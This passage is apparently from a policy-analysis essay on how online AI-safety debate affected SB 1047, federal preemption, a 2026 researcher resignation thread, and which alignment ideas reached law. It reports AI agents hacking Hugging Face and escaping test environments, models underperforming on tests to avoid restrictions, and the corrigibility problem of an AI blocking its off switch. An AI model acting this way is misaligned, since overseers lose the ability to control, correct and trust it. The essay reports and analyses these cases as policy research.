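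Lovely's *Lies and deception* traces how the claims spread. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, cited both Li and a letter by several members of Congress when she came out against the bill. OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the other members in its own letter. A legislator who received these statements could have counted a professor, a group of congressional Democrats, a former Speaker and a leading AI company as independent critics, though each later critic had relied partly on the earlier ones. According to a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, neither Li's essay nor the congressional statements mentioned that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in Li's start-up.

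Lofgren read the bill more fairly when she objected that companies would stop releasing open models if they could be liable for what other people did with them. Wiener had conceded that the developer of a very powerful open model would have to test it and install safeguards against any extremely dangerous abilities. Users can often remove safeguards from an open model by training it further, so a cautious company might decide not to release such a model. That would have affected only models more powerful than any then available, and supporters of the bill would say that a model able to help make a bioweapon should stay private. Still, discouraging open releases was a real drawback of the bill, even for developers who understood it correctly.

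The amendments partly fixed this problem. In August legislators made anyone who spent at least $10 million modifying a covered model responsible for the result, which relieved the original developer of some of the risk. Members of Congress also had objections that didn't depend on a misreading. In a later letter to the Speaker of the California Assembly, the House Science Committee Democrats argued that the tests and standards needed to carry out the bill were badly underdeveloped.

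### The size threshold

Critics of the threshold had a better case. The early text covered both models trained with more than 10^26 operations and models with similar capabilities. As algorithms improved, a start-up could have reached those capabilities with far less computation and fallen under a law meant for the largest companies.

Wiener's June amendments dealt with this by covering a newly trained model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. He wrote that he made the change to protect start-ups. After the amendments, claims that the bill covered ordinary start-ups were false, as was Y Combinator's suggestion that courts might apply it to Google's search algorithm.

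Y Combinator also argued that a fixed number of operations would not reliably indicate how dangerous future models were. Wiener wrote that he understood this concern and pointed to another amendment, which let a new state agency change the number after 2027. Andreessen Horowitz's formal reply of 2 August, *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), still called the bill's obstacles "unnecessary and arbitrary". By then the threshold was clear and excluded nearly everyone, though critics could fairly say that it did not measure danger.

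### The votes and the veto

The campaign changed few votes. The state Senate passed the bill 32–1 in May and approved the final version 29–9 in August, after the Assembly had passed it 49–15. Most of the new opponents in the Senate had not voted in May. Even these changes may owe more to Pelosi's statement and company lobbying than to anything online.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In the part of his message that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he objected that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. The online campaign had made almost the opposite complaint, that the bill would cover too many small developers. Newsom's argument is closer to what Google had privately told European governments, that size is a poor guide to risk.

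In the same post, Scott Alexander doubted that anybody held the opinion in Newsom's veto message, since Newsom had no plan for a stricter law. This is too dismissive, because smaller models do catch up with larger ones. But that is a reason to add capability tests to the bill, and the veto left California with no rule for large or small models.

The claim about open models probably reached the governor. Twelve days before the veto, he told a technology conference that he was worried about a chilling effect, particularly on open source. He could have heard this from Pelosi, a donor or his own staff as easily as from a post. Alexander, relying on anonymous supporters of the bill, credits the veto mostly to investors with long-standing ties to Newsom, especially Ron Conway, who had spent $200,000 to help him survive a recall election. Alexander thinks Andreessen Horowitz got most of the attention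 on Twitter but may not have had the most political influence. His sources were on the losing side and had no inside knowledge of the governor's office, so his explanation is plausible but has little direct evidence to support it.

Posts therefore changed the text of SB 1047, had little visible effect on the legislature's votes and may have contributed indirectly to the veto. Public opinion is unlikely to have decided the veto either, since Californians favoured the bill by 62 to 25 percent in a poll whose wording both sides had agreed on.

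Ball responded to the veto by suggesting that legislators split the bill into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protections and transparency. SB 53 included the last two a year later, but the governor's expert group had also recommended them.

### The federal bar on state AI laws

In May 2025, House Republicans added a clause to President Trump's tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The bill was more than 1,000 pages long, and the House passed it by 215 votes to 214.

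On 3 June Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, posted on X that she "did not know about this section", a clause on AI, and would have voted no if she had. Her post is unusually direct evidence that a legislator voted without knowing about an AI clause, but she did not say how she found out about it. The clause had been public for three weeks. Forty state attorneys general had written to Congress against it in May, and 260 state legislators sent a letter on the day she posted.

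Greene's post also made it harder for her to back down. The bill had to return to the House after the Senate amended it, and she had told a very large audience that she would vote against it if the clause was still there. The House had passed the bill in May by 215 to 214, and one supporter switching sides would have defeated it, so Republican leaders had reason to take a single member's promise seriously. Others on the right, including Steve Bannon on his podcast, attacked the clause as a gift to technology companies.

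In the Senate, Ted Cruz rewrote the clause as a condition for receiving some federal broadband money. At the end of June, he and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, agreed on a weaker version that would have lasted five years and exempted laws protecting children and performers. Blackburn withdrew about a day later, saying the exemptions were not good enough. Tennessee has a large music industry and a law against copying singers' voices with AI, which gave her a particular reason to object. She then joined Democrats in proposing to delete the clause.

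The Senate deleted the clause on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. The margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters voted for deletion once they knew they had lost. Blackburn's withdrawal explains the result better than any post, and Republican governors had also lobbied hard against the clause. Greene's post committed one vote in the House and drew many conservatives' attention to a clause they had missed. It is uncertain whether the post influenced senators, because the only evidence is its timing.

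## The resignation thread of September 2026 and the response in Washington

On 8 September 2026, fifteen months after Greene's post about the state-law clause, the AI researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and gave his reasons in seven posts on X. His thread reached a far larger audience than Greene's post. Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for action on AI. Most of the bills they turned to predated the thread, and Congress had enacted none of them by early December.

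### The thread and the replies

Coxon wrote that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He said that neither company was acting responsibly, that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who sounded calm in the press admitted their fear in private. He thought that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed they had to reach superintelligence first because nobody else would be careful.

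In the July break-outs, an OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Coxon thought such incidents had made it easier for American labs to agree on a slower pace. But he thought preventing a global race might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He did not propose a bill, and he addressed the last post to researchers at the labs rather than to legislators.

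Evan Hubinger, who defended responsible scaling policies in 2023 and now leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Hubinger's personal estimate of a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal blog, reports that two more Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", and that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the moment called for "extreme caution".

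The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to an Associated Press story on MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). By 13 September the first post had 169 million views. One person can account for several views on X, so the number of people reached was probably much smaller.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", on 12 September and told CNN the next day that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". In the essay, he shared Coxon's worries about AI that improves itself and about the Hugging Face attack. But he wrote that pacing did not mean halting training, and he left Anthropic to set its own pace while outside evaluators watched. paddo concludes that Amodei gave up nothing by agreeing. That seems a little unfair, since he was preparing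 to sell shares in Anthropic to the public, though the essay contained no enforceable promise.

### Washington's first week

The political response began on 9 September. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session of Congress on AI, and Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, wrote that Washington needed to "wake up". Rozen reported for Reuters the next day that the reaction was broader than it had been to earlier warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic staff, and included lawmakers who are seldom very active in debates about AI. Most were Democrats. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, mentioned on television a bill on catastrophic risks that he was already working on.

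Bernie Sanders invited senators of both parties to a private briefing the following week (Curi, 2026, *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*). The planned speakers included Geoffrey Hinton and Max Tegmark, who had both been warning about AI for years. OpenAI also emailed congressional offices on 9 September to urge them to pass AI safety legislation.

Some members were unmoved. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes a senior House Democrat who said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and who thought people with such extreme predictions usually undermined their own credibility. The member also supported a special committee on AI, partly because it would save their staff from having to learn the subject.

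Republican leaders showed no urgency. The House had four working days left before a six-week recess that would run past the November elections. A letter urged Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel the recess (Solender, 2026, *Mike Johnson urged to cancel House recess over AI warnings*), but he kept to the schedule and said that companies could "self-police". On 14 September President Trump wrote on Truth Social that AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX". He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the country had one.

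### The bills were mostly older

Several early reports credited the thread for a bill. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) says it brought together three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate on one bill. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) describes the same bill as "motivated largely" by the resignation, citing people with knowledge of the talks who had spoken to Semafor.

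The senators were Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, and they had started work well before Coxon resigned. On 30 July, Klobuchar said that she and Thune would advance a bill on AI risks "immediately" after the August recess (Whitford, 2026, *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*). Thune told Reuters that month that he had been working on it "for quite a while". Their aides said it built on an earlier bill, which the Commerce Committee approved in July 2024 (Sen. John Thune's office, 2024, *Thune Applauds Passage of Bipartisan AI Bill in Senate Commerce Committee*).

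The claim that the thread produced this bill therefore fails a hoop test. The thread may have hurried the senators, but there is little evidence that it did. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that the senators might introduce the bill the following week, about when Klobuchar had said in July that they would.

The thread may still have changed what was in the bill. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) describes the version under discussion on 11 September. Developers of the most advanced models would have a "duty of care" to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. States would lose the power to enforce their own laws on some of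 the same risks. The 2024 bill had dealt mainly with transparency and accountability, so the senators had gone much further since then. A draft from August would show whether they did so before the thread, but they had not published one. The July hacks had also given them a separate reason to go further.

Other members promoted bills they had already filed. According to PYMNTS's *Senators to Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Provide Federal Oversight of AI Risks* (2025), Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were due to introduce theirs on 29 September 2025. That was almost a year before Coxon resigned. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced their "kill switch" bill in the House on 23 July 2026, days after the Hugging Face attack, according to a July episode of *The Framework Podcast* (2026).

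The Sanders–Casar bill is harder to date. In the days after the thread, Sanders was still saying that he and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, "will soon be introducing" it. They therefore cannot have filed it before the thread, on 3 September, as some accounts have it. paddo says Sanders was already drafting the bill when Coxon resigned, which would explain the confusion.

| Measure | Sponsors | Main contents | Before 8 September |
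|---|---|---|---|
| Senate safety bill | Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | Duty of care, power to block releases, limits on state laws | In negotiation since July at the latest |
| S. 2938 | Hawley and Blumenthal | Energy Department programme to test advanced AI for risks including loss of control | In Congress since autumn 2025 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu and Moran | A way for people to shut down powerful models, and federal power to order it | In the House since July 2026 |
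| Frontier Act | Obernolte and Trahan | Published safety frameworks, and a three-year bar on state laws about AI development | Already introduced |
| Pause bill | Sanders and Casar | Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | Probably in draft, but not filed |
| Kill-switch bill | John Kennedy | A kill switch for AI | No sign of it |

Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) gives the fullest account of what these bills contained and where they stood in mid-September. The Frontier Act was the broadest, and its central duty resembles the one that California, New York and Illinois had already adopted from the companies' own policies. Kennedy's bill is the most likely of them to have been prompted by the thread. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the plan a week after Coxon's posts, but Lieu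 and Moran had proposed the same remedy in July.

The reasons members of Congress gave in their letters concerned the hacks, not Coxon's thread. Hawley wrote to OpenAI the day after the thread, but his questions were about Hugging Face. When he and Blumenthal asked Senate leaders for a vote on their bill, they wrote of "rogue AI agent swarms" that had hacked public websites, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

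There is much better evidence that the thread affected what politicians said than that it affected their bills. Several members of Congress responded to it directly within a day, and Cruz called it "scary as hell". The thread influenced the agenda by putting AI risk at the top of the news in a week when few members would otherwise have discussed it, and by giving sponsors of neglected bills an audience. The only evidence that it influenced the bills themselves is their timing, and for most of them the timing doesn't fit that explanation.

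### Earlier resignations that drew less attention

Other safety researchers had left with similar warnings. In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where he had jointly led the Superalignment team, and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic with a public warning in February 2026. paddo gives the number of views for all three:

| Resignation | Company | Views of the post | Coxon's views as a multiple |
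|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, May 2024 | OpenAI | About 6 million | 28 |
| Mrinank Sharma, February 2026 | Anthropic | About 1 million | 169 |
| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | Anthropic | 169 million by 13 September | – |

Seniority can't explain the difference, because Leike had run one of the best-known alignment teams in the world, while Coxon worked on pretraining and had been at Anthropic for only about four months. Coxon's claim was starker, though. A reader could take Leike's complaint about one company's priorities as an office dispute, but not Coxon's posts.

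paddo thinks the thread spread because colleagues confirmed it. After the earlier resignations, he says, the companies' staff had mostly stayed silent. Zvi Mowshowitz called what happened this time a "preference cascade", in which people who have kept an opinion to themselves discover that others share it and start to say so. The timing fits. The Next Web had already quoted Hubinger's reply by half past midnight in California, only hours after the thread appeared, so it could have contributed to most of the views. But Hubinger may also have replied because the thread was already spreading.

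In June 2024, a few weeks after Leike left, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already signed an open letter about the risks of AI and the pressure on staff not to discuss them. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. In 2026 the head of alignment science at Anthropic used his own name and gave a number. A legislator can dismiss a departing employee as disgruntled more easily than one who is staying and says the same thing.

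The summer's hacks are the other strong explanation. Leike and Sharma both resigned before the hacks, when legislators had to imagine a model escaping its developers' control. By September, OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced that this had happened. Rozen cites both the hacks and the researchers' warnings as reasons for the pressure on Congress. But the hacks became public in July, so they can't explain the exact week in September when the rush of statements came.

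Changes in X probably explain much less. If X now shows popular posts to more people than it did in 2024, the comparison with Leike is misleading. But Sharma resigned only seven months before Coxon, and a change since then would have had to multiply a post's audience more than a hundredfold to explain the gap on its own. Recommendation systems also magnify small differences, because they show people more of whatever others are already reacting to, so a post could get 28 times the views without being nearly 28 times as interesting.

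The elections gave members who were campaigning a reason to comment, but left Congress almost no time to pass legislation. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, told Politico that AI was among the issues his voters raised most. Democrats could also blame Republicans, who controlled both houses, for doing nothing. The elections can't be the main reason that Coxon got more attention than Leike, since Leike also resigned in an election year.

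The hacks most likely made loss of control a practical concern gradually, while the thread and Hubinger's reply determined when members spoke up. If Coxon had posted the same words in February, they might well have had no more effect than Sharma's.

### The charge of orchestration

David Sacks and the other *All-In* hosts had called the reaction an organised "doomer" campaign, and sceptics of the thread offered some evidence for this. Eighteen minutes before Coxon's first post, the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive that quoted him, and three AI policy accounts shared the post within 15 minutes. Other sceptics pointed to money that donors concerned about AI safety had given to fellowships in the field.

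The 18 minutes do show planning, because a newspaper can't interview a man about his resignation and publish the story before he announces it unless he told the paper in advance. paddo answers that this is an ordinary press embargo, an agreement to hold a story until a set time, and that anyone leaving a job with something to say would arrange one. The three quick posts are weaker evidence of planning, because people who write about AI policy all day would notice a story like this in minutes.

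Planning an announcement is also different from orchestrating a resignation. To show that the resignation was orchestrated, Sacks would need evidence such as messages from August in which an advocacy group recruited Coxon or wrote his posts, and nobody has produced any. The funding claims are even vaguer, though paddo notes that nobody has answered them in detail. Coxon gave up his equity in Anthropic by leaving, which makes it less likely that he resigned as part of a publicity campaign. Hubinger, Marks and Benton still worked for the company whose conduct they were describing.

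Critics had a stronger case about Coxon's experience. A casual reader of "three years" at "both OpenAI and Anthropic" could easily assume he had worked at each for a long time, when he had spent nearly all of the three years at OpenAI. This weakens his authority on what people at Anthropic say in private, but it matters less because people who knew Anthropic far better said he was right.

### What happened to the measures by December

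The Senate talks faltered almost at once. On 11 September Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that senators disagreed about how far the bill should go. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted independent testing and opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was weak. Five days later Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the window for action before the elections was "essentially shut".

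By the end of the month Cruz and Klobuchar both said that the talks were at a standstill. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes Cruz as saying that the committee could now take up the bill only in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the elections and the new Congress. Newsquawk, a financial news service, summarised a report by Punchbowl that the three senators had been close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. The most widely read thread in the history of the debate had not got the negotiators to finish the bill, but a company with access to them could delay it, whether it wanted a stronger bill or a weaker one.

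The other bills had no more success. Hawley and Blumenthal did not get their vote before the recess, and neither kill-switch bill came close to one. In California, Governor Newsom did sign two AI safety bills around this time, SB 813 and AB 1405. According to LaCasse, SB 813 requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess frontier models, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors. The legislature had to finish with both by the end of August, before the thread appeared, so the thread can't explain why they passed.

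Trump's position changed more than Congress's. The Washington Examiner reported that on 4 October, less than three weeks after the "hoax" post, he announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Reuters, he said in early November "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

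The thread is one possible cause of the task force, but the only evidence is again the timing. Officials had been worried about what frontier models could do to computer security since Anthropic's Mythos in the spring, and the White House had shown companies a voluntary plan for reviewing new models in August. The choice of an intelligence chief suggests that Trump was thinking more about national security than about the extinction Coxon had warned of. Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the Frontier Act, had argued in September that AI safety should be overseen in public view by the Commerce Department, "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus".

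Democrats then won both houses of Congress on 3 November by wide margins. Transformer's analysis found little sign that AI had decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so the thread did not produce the new majority. But the analysis also judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) reported that leading Democrats demanded new restrictions on AI on 25 November, this time in response to Axios's own reporting on safety alarms inside the AI companies.

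Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses. House Democrats have discussed a select committee on AI with subpoena power, an idea that Lieu and Foster were promoting in September. The House can create one without the Senate or the president. A new safety law will still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.

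## Which alignment ideas gain traction, and why

After Coxon's thread, members of Congress promoted kill switches, safety frameworks and a federal programme to test for loss of control. Alignment researchers have published many other ideas online over about twenty years, most of which have never appeared in a bill. Comparing the ideas that officials adopted with those they didn't gives some indication of why some gain traction.

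### Seven ideas in official texts

Loss of control has gained the most traction of any alignment idea, but three others have also done well. The first is deceptive behaviour, in which a model systematically produces false beliefs in people, for example by deliberately doing badly on a test. The second is capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which the promises in safety frameworks take effect. The third is automated AI research, in which AI does the work of the people who build it.

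Corrigibility, eliciting latent knowledge and the mathematical theory of agency have gained little traction. Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to let people correct it or shut it down. Nate Soares and colleagues explained in 2015 why it is hard to build in. Suppose an AI scores 10 for finishing its task and 0 if somebody switches it off. It then does better by stopping people from reaching the switch. Its designers could also award 10 points for being switched off, but then it has no reason to keep the switch working. If they award 11, it will try to get itself switched off.

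Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when nobody can check the answer. Paul Christiano and colleagues published the best-known account in 2021. In their example, an AI guards a diamond while people watch through a camera, and a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens. The AI may have worked out that the diamond is gone. But if people trained it by rewarding answers that looked right to them, it may have learned to report what someone watching the camera would believe. Their organisation paid $274,000 in prizes for proposed solutions in 2022, but none of the proposals solved the problem.

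The mathematical theory of agency is an attempt to define what it means for a system to have goals and act on them, including when the system is part of the world it reasons about.

The table shows the closest match for each idea in four sets of official texts. The British column covers the October 2023 paper on safety processes and the paper that introduced the AI Safety Institute a few days later. A dash means there is no close match.

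| Idea | EU Code, 2025 | California and Illinois laws | UK papers, 2023 | International AI Safety Report 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | One of four risks every signatory must assess | A catastrophic risk, and a reportable incident if it causes death or injury | A frontier risk to test for | Has its own section |
| Deceptive behaviour | Defined in the glossary | Reportable if it subverts monitoring and increases catastrophic risk | An ability to test for | Reviews laboratory experiments |
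| Capability thresholds | Required, as risk tiers | Companies must describe their own | Recommended to companies | Discussed, with doubts about where to set them |
| Automated AI research | A listed source of risk | Not named, but companies must assess internal use | An ability to track | Could speed up loss of control |
| Corrigibility | "Resistance to goal modification" | "Evading the control" of developer or user | Adapting to people's attempts to intervene | Research on keeping AI responsive to oversight |
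| Eliciting latent knowledge | Evaluators' access to model internals | – | – | An experiment in which AI became more convincing but no more accurate |
| Mathematical theory of agency | "Goal-pursuing", undefined | – | – | Research on AI that predicts without acting |

Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* points out that officials use the phrase "loss of control" without agreeing on what it means. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. California's SB 53, in AGORA's copy, does not define it. Suppose a model copies itself to an outside server and harms nobody. A company that had signed the Code would normally have to tell the AI Office within five days. Under SB 53, it would have to report this only if the model had deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

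The Code names automated AI research, but AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that the Code leaves out models that a company uses only internally, where such research would happen. SB 53 doesn't name automated AI research but requires large developers to assess the risks of internal use.

The state laws are also weaker evidence of traction than the same number of independently written laws would be. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's definitions almost word for word, and Davis Wright Tremaine calls the definition of catastrophic risk virtually identical in all three states. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) instead gives New York's figure as 100 deaths or injuries, not 50, but 100 was the figure in the bill before it was rewritten. The Illinois law is evidence that California's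 text was easy to copy, but not that a second group of legislators studied alignment and reached the same view.

Alignment theory has had more success as research that governments support than as a source of rules for developers. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, has funded it since 2025 through its Alignment Project, whose grants don't require developers to do anything.

### Testing the explanations

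Christiano's work provides the best comparison. Within about two years, at the same organisation, he worked on both eliciting latent knowledge and the framework behind responsible scaling policies. Eliciting latent knowledge remained a research problem, while the framework became part of several laws. His reputation can't explain the difference, and neither can the forums, since people discussed both ideas in largely the same ones.

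A prestigious backer may still help an idea gain traction. Bengio had a leading role in both the EU Code and the international report, which give loss of control a prominent place. But the British government had named loss of control as a frontier risk before either document existed.

Brevity explains even less about which ideas gain traction. "Loss of control" fits easily into a speech, but "corrigibility" is a single word, and the diamond story takes a minute to tell. It probably matters more whether a listener understands the phrase without a definition. That helps explain why officials wrote about models resisting modification and left out the technical term. It doesn't explain why capability thresholds gained traction, since the phrase would make a poor slogan.

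It seems to have helped loss of control to be grouped with risks that people already feared. The Code lists it with weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and SB 53 lists it with weapons and crimes that a model commits unsupervised. An official who had already accepted a law about bioweapons needed to add only one more item. But a popular fear is not enough to get an idea into these texts, since politicians mention unemployment and competition with China at least as often, and neither list includes them.

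Experiments did more to get deceptive behaviour into policy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models that scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would trigger restrictions. The Code's definition of deception includes a model that detects a test and underperforms. SB 53 exempts deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", so its drafters must have known that researchers provoke models into deceiving them. All three documents reflect alignment research, but their drafters could have learned of it from preprints or expert advice as easily as from posts.

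Experimental evidence can't explain why officials took up the idea of loss of control. They adopted it in 2023, and in February 2026 the international report still found too little evidence to say whether the behaviour of current models would develop into loss of control. The escapes from test environments in July 2026 came after both the Code and SB 53.

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) suggests a related explanation, that many communities reject long chains of hypotheticals as a reason to act now. This need not be hostility to science, because people who can't assess a technical argument have to decide which experts to trust. The theory of agency fits this explanation well. Arguments about loss of control often depend on a similar chain of reasoning, but a law can name loss of control without including the reasoning.

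Capability thresholds clearly benefited from being measurable triggers. Loss of control has no such trigger. The international report says it is hard to assess how likely a model must be to undermine control before mandatory measures are justified. SB 53 avoids this difficulty by counting deaths, injuries and property damage. An idea can therefore enter law without a good way to measure it, but officials then have trouble acting before the harm occurs.

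The explanation that best fits the table is that legislators already had a legal tool for the ideas that succeeded. They knew how to require companies to publish a plan or report an accident, and all four ideas could be written into such a requirement. Nobody has drafted a comparable requirement from the mathematics of agency. Corrigibility is a partial exception, because legislators have repeatedly proposed its simplest version, an off switch. SB 1047 contained a shutdown requirement, and the kill-switch bills of 2026 revived the idea. None of these bills became law. An off switch is also of little use if the model can prevent people from using it, which is the problem Soares and colleagues were trying to solve.

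Seven ideas are too few to establish why some gain traction and others don't. The successful ones are also mostly dangers or ways to detect them, while the others are unsolved research problems. Corrigibility might have gained as much traction if researchers had found a reliable way to produce it, because a law could then have required companies to use that method.

### Studies of the online community

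*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), is the main study of the community behind these ideas. It describes them as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge, and traces the group's roots to effective altruism and the study of existential risk. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has directed a lot of money to AI safety.

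They examined four ways the community recruits people and develops ideas: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that these reinforce one another. A student might discover the field on a forum, get career advice from people she met there, join an AI company and then read safety papers on the same forum. Members later take the community's ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations. The prizes for eliciting latent knowledge show that the community can promote an idea energetically among researchers without getting it into a law.

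*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls the study by Ahmed and colleagues an ethnography. It highlights two of the study's findings, the community's reliance on trust and reputation and the risk of a monoculture, and proposes disclosure rules so that outsiders can check claims. Ahmed and colleagues asked how the community forms and sustains itself, and chose not to examine rival communities in depth. Their design therefore can't show whether alignment ideas did better with officials than other ideas, or why. Tech Policy Press's *Contesting AI Safety* cites the study for the claim that this culture drives much of today's policymaking, but the design can't support that claim.

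*From Paperclips to Bombs*, a study of LessWrong, reports that the forum's moderators check every newcomer's first contribution and that votes from members with higher standing count for more. This keeps out careless posts, but it also gives established members more influence over which ideas get attention. The study cites survey figures showing that more than half of members worked in computing and 63.9 percent accepted consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make actions right or wrong. The forum does allow disagreement, and it hosted the criticism of scaling policies in 2023. A member also posted Ahmed and colleagues' abstract there, and commenters complained about the long paragraphs.

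Other recent work examines what the community leaves out. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that defining AI safety as any project to reduce harm from AI conflicts with how researchers in the field talk, partly because those researchers tend to describe their goal as preventing catastrophes from future systems. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2025) reviews the unstated assumptions behind existential risk and argues for paying less attention to the worst possible outcome and more to how people build AI into institutions. Neither measures influence on officials, but both help explain why "AI safety" in a government document often means something narrower than the words suggest.

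### Money and staff

Critics say these ideas succeeded because wealthy donors paid for people to carry them into government. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

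Open Philanthropy had also given $15.5 million that spring to RAND, a research organisation, and $97 million since 2019 to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that the focus on existential dangers would distract legislators from bias, misinformation and privacy. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight objected to fellows working on subjects where their funders had policy interests.

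Those accused disputed most of this. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the programme pursued no particular policy goals, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks and did not direct fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, and that many of its grantees did not share its concerns. Senate offices said senators made their own decisions. RAND said funders could not influence its findings.

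Some of these replies are stronger than others. In a 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", although it also said it valued ideological diversity. Zwetsloot's point that Congress lacks technical staff is harder to rebut, because without fellows an office might have had to rely on company lobbyists.

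The network's best-documented request was for licensing. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott of RAND emailed a proposal to require licences for advanced AI, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staffers of both parties. He asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet because, RAND told Politico, it was not final. Alstott had far more direct access than a blogger normally has, but Congress has still not passed a licensing law. Requirements to publish frameworks and report incidents did become law, first in California, where federal fellows had no vote to influence.

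The influence of money is hard to separate from the influence of writing, because donors also pay for the writing. Open Philanthropy gave $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety, which later organised the statement on extinction. Such grants probably help explain why officials heard about alignment more often than about other problems. They do much less to explain why officials took up some alignment ideas and ignored others, since donors supported both kinds.

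Companies spent money on the other side. In 2024 a loose campaign that included IBM, Meta, Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz told Congress that strict rules would give China the lead. Ted Lieu, who had said the year before that AI freaked him out, said he would need to know exactly what harm a law would prevent. Jay Obernolte called licensing the wrong path. Two years later Lieu and Obernolte were sponsoring the AI Kill Switch Act and the Frontier Act, so the campaign's effect on them either didn't last or never extended to milder rules.

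The largest political action committee in the field, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its organisers say they want one national framework instead of differing state laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in early 2026. Both groups began spending too late to have shaped the EU Code. Industry money explains why many duties are weak better than it explains the ideas in them. New York's legislation, for example, lost its ban on unreasonably risky releases but kept the language of catastrophic risk.

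### Rival ideas and where officials took them up

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published "AI as Normal Technology" in April 2025 through the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The essay was therefore not strictly informal, but they have promoted its argument in a newsletter that now has the same name. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because companies first have to find uses for it, reorganise work around it and satisfy regulators.

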